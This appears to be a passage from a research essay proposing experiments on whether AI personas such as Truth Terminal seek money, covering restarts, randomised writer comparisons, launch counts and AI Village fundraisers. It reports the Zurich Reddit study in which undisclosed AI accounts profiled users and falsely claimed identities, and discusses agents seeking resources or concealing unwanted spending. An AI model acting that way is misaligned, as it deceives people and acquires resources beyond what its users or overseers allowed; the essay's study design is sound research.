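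A researcher could easily test whether a persona requests money consistently. They could start it afresh 50 times under each of ten differently worded prompts, none of which mentions money, and count how many of the 500 runs contain a request for it. For comparison, the same model should also play characters who have no use for money. Zerhoudi and colleagues used similar reasoning on Moltbook. They attribute the volume of posts and the amount of spam to the site's instructions, because both changed when the instructions did. They attribute the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary to the models, because these stayed the same.

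Audience reactions can also lead a persona to ask for money. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month, found that they posted more after a post received many upvotes, and that their later posts moved away from the character they were supposed to have. Testers should therefore hide all replies and likes from the model in half of the runs. If requests for money increase only in the runs where replies and likes are visible, the followers' reactions are probably the cause.

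Training a model without stories about money-seeking AIs would take more work, because somebody would have to filter the training text and train the model from scratch. The experiment could rule out imitation of fictional AIs but not of people, because the filtered text would still be full of people who want money.

### Better models, smaller gifts

AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers and streams what they do, has run two charity fundraisers a year apart. They are the closest thing so far to a test of whether better models attract more money from people who cannot profit. The 2025 fundraiser began with four agents and ran for 30 days at about two hours a day. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*). In 2026, much more capable agents raised only $510, 74% less than the 2025 total (Tekofsky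 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*).

This result is weaker evidence against the precursor reading than it first appears, because several things besides the models had changed. In 2025, people could join the agents' chat, where they offered help and were the main source of donations. In 2026, only agents could use the chat, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. One of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), wrote in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* that the human overseer had forbidden unsolicited outreach to people, a rule that would keep anyone from raising much money.

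Tekofsky also thinks the novelty of an AI-run fundraiser had worn off, as one would expect on the art-and-speculation reading. In the comments on *Season Recap of the Village*, a reader asked how much of the 2025 money came from donors amused that the fundraisers were bots. The reply was that it was hard to say how much anonymous humans would have raised. Another comment put the running costs at about $3,700 a month, nearly twice what the agents had collected.

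### A randomised comparison of writers

A randomised experiment could answer that reader's question. Researchers would recruit consenting adults and ask each to follow one comic character for two weeks on a private website that looks like a social media feed. Every character would be a talking machine that asks for money to stay online. A leading current model would write the character for some participants, an older and weaker model for others, and a professional comedy writer for the rest. Half of each group would see a label saying that an AI writes the posts, and the other half would see one saying that a comedian does. Researchers would assign both the writer and the label at random.

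In this experiment, researchers can change what the model wrote without changing what people believe about its author, or the reverse. The two are mixed together in the history of Truth Terminal, though only the belief changed when the price of GOAT fell after a spelling mistake.

The writers have to work from the same description of each character and post equally often. The researchers should publish the writers' first drafts, because otherwise the experiment would partly measure an editor's taste. Each kind of writer should write for at least 20 characters. With only one character each, the AI might do better just because the comedian wrote unusually badly that month.

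Writing speed and length should also be limited, since they could reveal an AI author. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write as briefly and slowly as human debaters, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. But the same limits removed its advantage in persuasion, so the experiment should include an extra group that follows the leading model without these limits. A control group would follow an AI character that never asks for anything.

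At the end of the two weeks, every participant would receive £1 and could keep it or give any part of it to the character. Gifts would pay for computing or for the comedian's time, which would keep the character online for longer after the study. The main measure would be the average gift. Researchers would also record how many people give anything and how many volunteer to help the character in other ways. Three months later they would offer everyone another £1, because an effect that disappears by then is a poor basis for lasting influence.

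Researchers should ask participants who they think wrote the posts only after the first donation. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) similarly had people rate posts for trustworthiness before judging which ones an AI had altered. If most participants guess correctly despite a false label, the labels have not worked, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the writing from the effect of participants' beliefs about who wrote it.

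The experiment would need several thousand people. The margins of error that Hackenburg and colleagues report for their donation experiment imply that individual gifts out of £1 had a standard deviation of roughly 43p. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5p difference between two kinds of writer, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 43² ÷ 5² ≈ 1,160

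The three kinds of writer, the extra group and the control group would together need about 5,800 people, or somewhat more if the characters differ a lot in popularity. That is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues tried to persuade 6,923 people across four experiments. The bonuses would cost at most £5,800 per round, but paying participants for two weeks of reading would cost much more.

If the leading model raised more than both the weaker model and the comedians, whatever the label, that would support the precursor reading, because its writing would have raised money that earlier models and talented people could not. If only the label mattered, that would support the art-and-speculation reading, which holds that people are paying for the idea of a machine. If the model only matched the comedians, Truth Terminal's posts would look less remarkable, but the result could still matter because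 an operator can run a thousand copies of a model but not hire a thousand comedians.

A company with its own chatbot could run a larger version. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), researchers worked with the platform Agnes AI to randomly assign 9,586 new users to a warm, engaging persona or a neutral, businesslike one. Both personas used the same model and differed only in their instructions. Researchers could vary requests for money in the same way if users had agreed to take part.

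### What the experiment must not do

That agreement was missing from an experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how a team from the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025. The software guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailored its arguments accordingly. In about 43% of the 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as being a trauma counsellor.

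Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers withdrew their draft paper, and the lead investigator received a formal warning. The secrecy also made the data less useful, because the public archive doesn't record which model wrote which comment, so outsiders cannot compare the models.

A study of personas can avoid most of this by telling participants at the start that they may be reading an AI or a human, that the label may be false, and that the character will ask for money. The warning is worth giving even though it may make people more careful than they would be on X, so the experiment may underestimate what a persona could raise there. Participants should give only from the bonus, and the characters should not invent sick children or pretend to suffer. Researchers should exclude minors, watch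 for people who become distressed or attached, and tell everyone afterwards who wrote the posts.

### Counting every launch

The experiment would measure small gifts from ordinary people, so it would miss the rare patron who sends $50,000. To find out how often such gifts occur, researchers would have to count all the persona accounts launched in a given period, including those that nobody notices. They should preregister the count by publishing their definitions and planned analysis before they collect any data. Otherwise they could see which accounts did well and then choose a definition of success that fits those accounts.

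Suppose the count covers three months. An account qualifies if its profile says that an AI writes the posts and it has posted at least five times. Researchers would search X every day and check the websites where people launch agents and tokens, to find accounts before those accounts succeed or vanish. They would then follow every account for a year, even if it stopped posting after a week. *MoltNet* suggests that the number of accounts is manageable, at least on a site whose data is easy to collect.

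Successes and failures should be counted by operator rather than by account. On Moltbook, there were about 88 claimed agents for every human account. If one person launches 88 copies of a persona and they all fail, that is closer to one failure than to 88.

For each operator, the researchers would record:

- **Money:** how much the account received, valued at what a sale would have brought in rather than at the last traded price.
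- **Givers:** whether the money came from the operator, token traders, AI enthusiasts or other people.
- **Control:** who can spend it, checked by attestation where the operator provides one.
- **Human work:** how many hours a week the operator spends choosing posts, making deals or fixing the software.
- **Model:** which model writes the posts, and when the operator changes it.
- **Survival:** whether the account still runs, and who pays for it.

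The main result could be the share of operators whose accounts received at least $1,000 in a year from people who held none of the persona's tokens. Even if that share were zero, it would be more useful than another report of a single account that made millions. If researchers studied 3,000 operators and the true rate were one in 1,000, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such account. If they found none, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

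The count also needs comparison groups. For each AI persona, researchers would follow a human-run comedy account that started in the same week with a similar subject and audience, and for each persona's token, a memecoin with no AI behind it. The subject matters because AI and human accounts tend to write about different things, and researchers could mistake a topic's appeal for the writer's skill. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that posts on X that received fact-checking notes from an AI were more often about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience than posts that received notes only from people.

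Better models will probably arrive during the year, and some operators will adopt them quickly. Those operators may also be the most motivated and best funded, so a rise in their income after they switch would be weak evidence that the new model caused it. Researchers could offer free upgrades to a randomly chosen half of the operators and compare the incomes of the two halves.

Researchers could arrange withdrawals in a similar way. If 200 operators agreed to take part, researchers could pay a randomly chosen 100 of them to leave their accounts alone for a month. An account might keep attracting gifts for that long because of its existing fame, so gifts from new patrons would be the most informative. Operators might secretly keep intervening, but attestations could catch some of them, and timing analysis might provide a weaker check.

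A count of public accounts raises fewer ethical problems than an experiment, but it still raises some. Blockchain records can reveal what a particular person gave and how much money they have left, so the researchers should publish totals and keep donors' addresses private. They should not own any of the tokens. They should wait until the year is over before naming successful accounts, since traders would buy whatever a university appeared to endorse.

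### Signs that no longer help

Some things that looked remarkable in 2024 are now ordinary. Truth Terminal could not buy anything, and people debated what would happen if it could. OpenAI now sells personal agents called Dots, which can make purchases through accounts their users connect. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to a cheaper subscription tier on 2 December 2026. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that Dot and its rival from Meta can also access their users' emails, logins and calendars.

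A wallet, a purchase or access to somebody's email is about equally likely under either reading. Most agents that buy things do so because their users want the items. Spending that the user did not want would help tell the readings apart if the agent concealed it or repeated it after being told to stop, and if researchers could rule out a software fault.

A token's success has become equally uninformative, because traders will buy a coin connected to almost any story about AI. Li mentions a memecoin that rose by 1,800% on the idea that Moltbook's agents were sentient, although people appear to have been behind much of what made the site famous.

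Talk about freedom, money and fear of deletion was never strong evidence, and it gets weaker as more of it appears online. The training data of a 2026 model may include thousands of posts by and about Truth Terminal. If that model generates requests for a wallet and a better processor, it may simply be continuing a familiar kind of story.

### Influence without a goal

The tests might well give mixed results, because they measure different things. The randomised comparison tests whether a model's writing can bring in money, while the restarts and reworded prompts test whether the model tends to ask for money without being told to. Summerfield and colleagues call these capability and propensity, and warn that one need not increase with the other.

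A model could raise far more money than any comedian, yet ask for it only when instructed to. It would then have real influence without having sought it. The precursor reading would be right that AI can get resources from people, but it would be wrong to conclude that the AI was trying to.

A model could also ask for money in every run, under every prompt, and raise none because its appeals are tedious. Researchers who looked only at income would miss this habit. The habit would still be worrying, because a more persuasive successor could inherit it.

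Truth Terminal may be a mixed case. Mitew calls it a "quasi-agent". Ayrey told Agnew that the model persuaded him and also that he chose among its outputs. These statements are compatible, because a text can change what its reader does even if the reader helped to select it. To find out whether the model also had a steady tendency to seek money, someone would have to run the original weights and prompts several hundred times without Ayrey's involvement.
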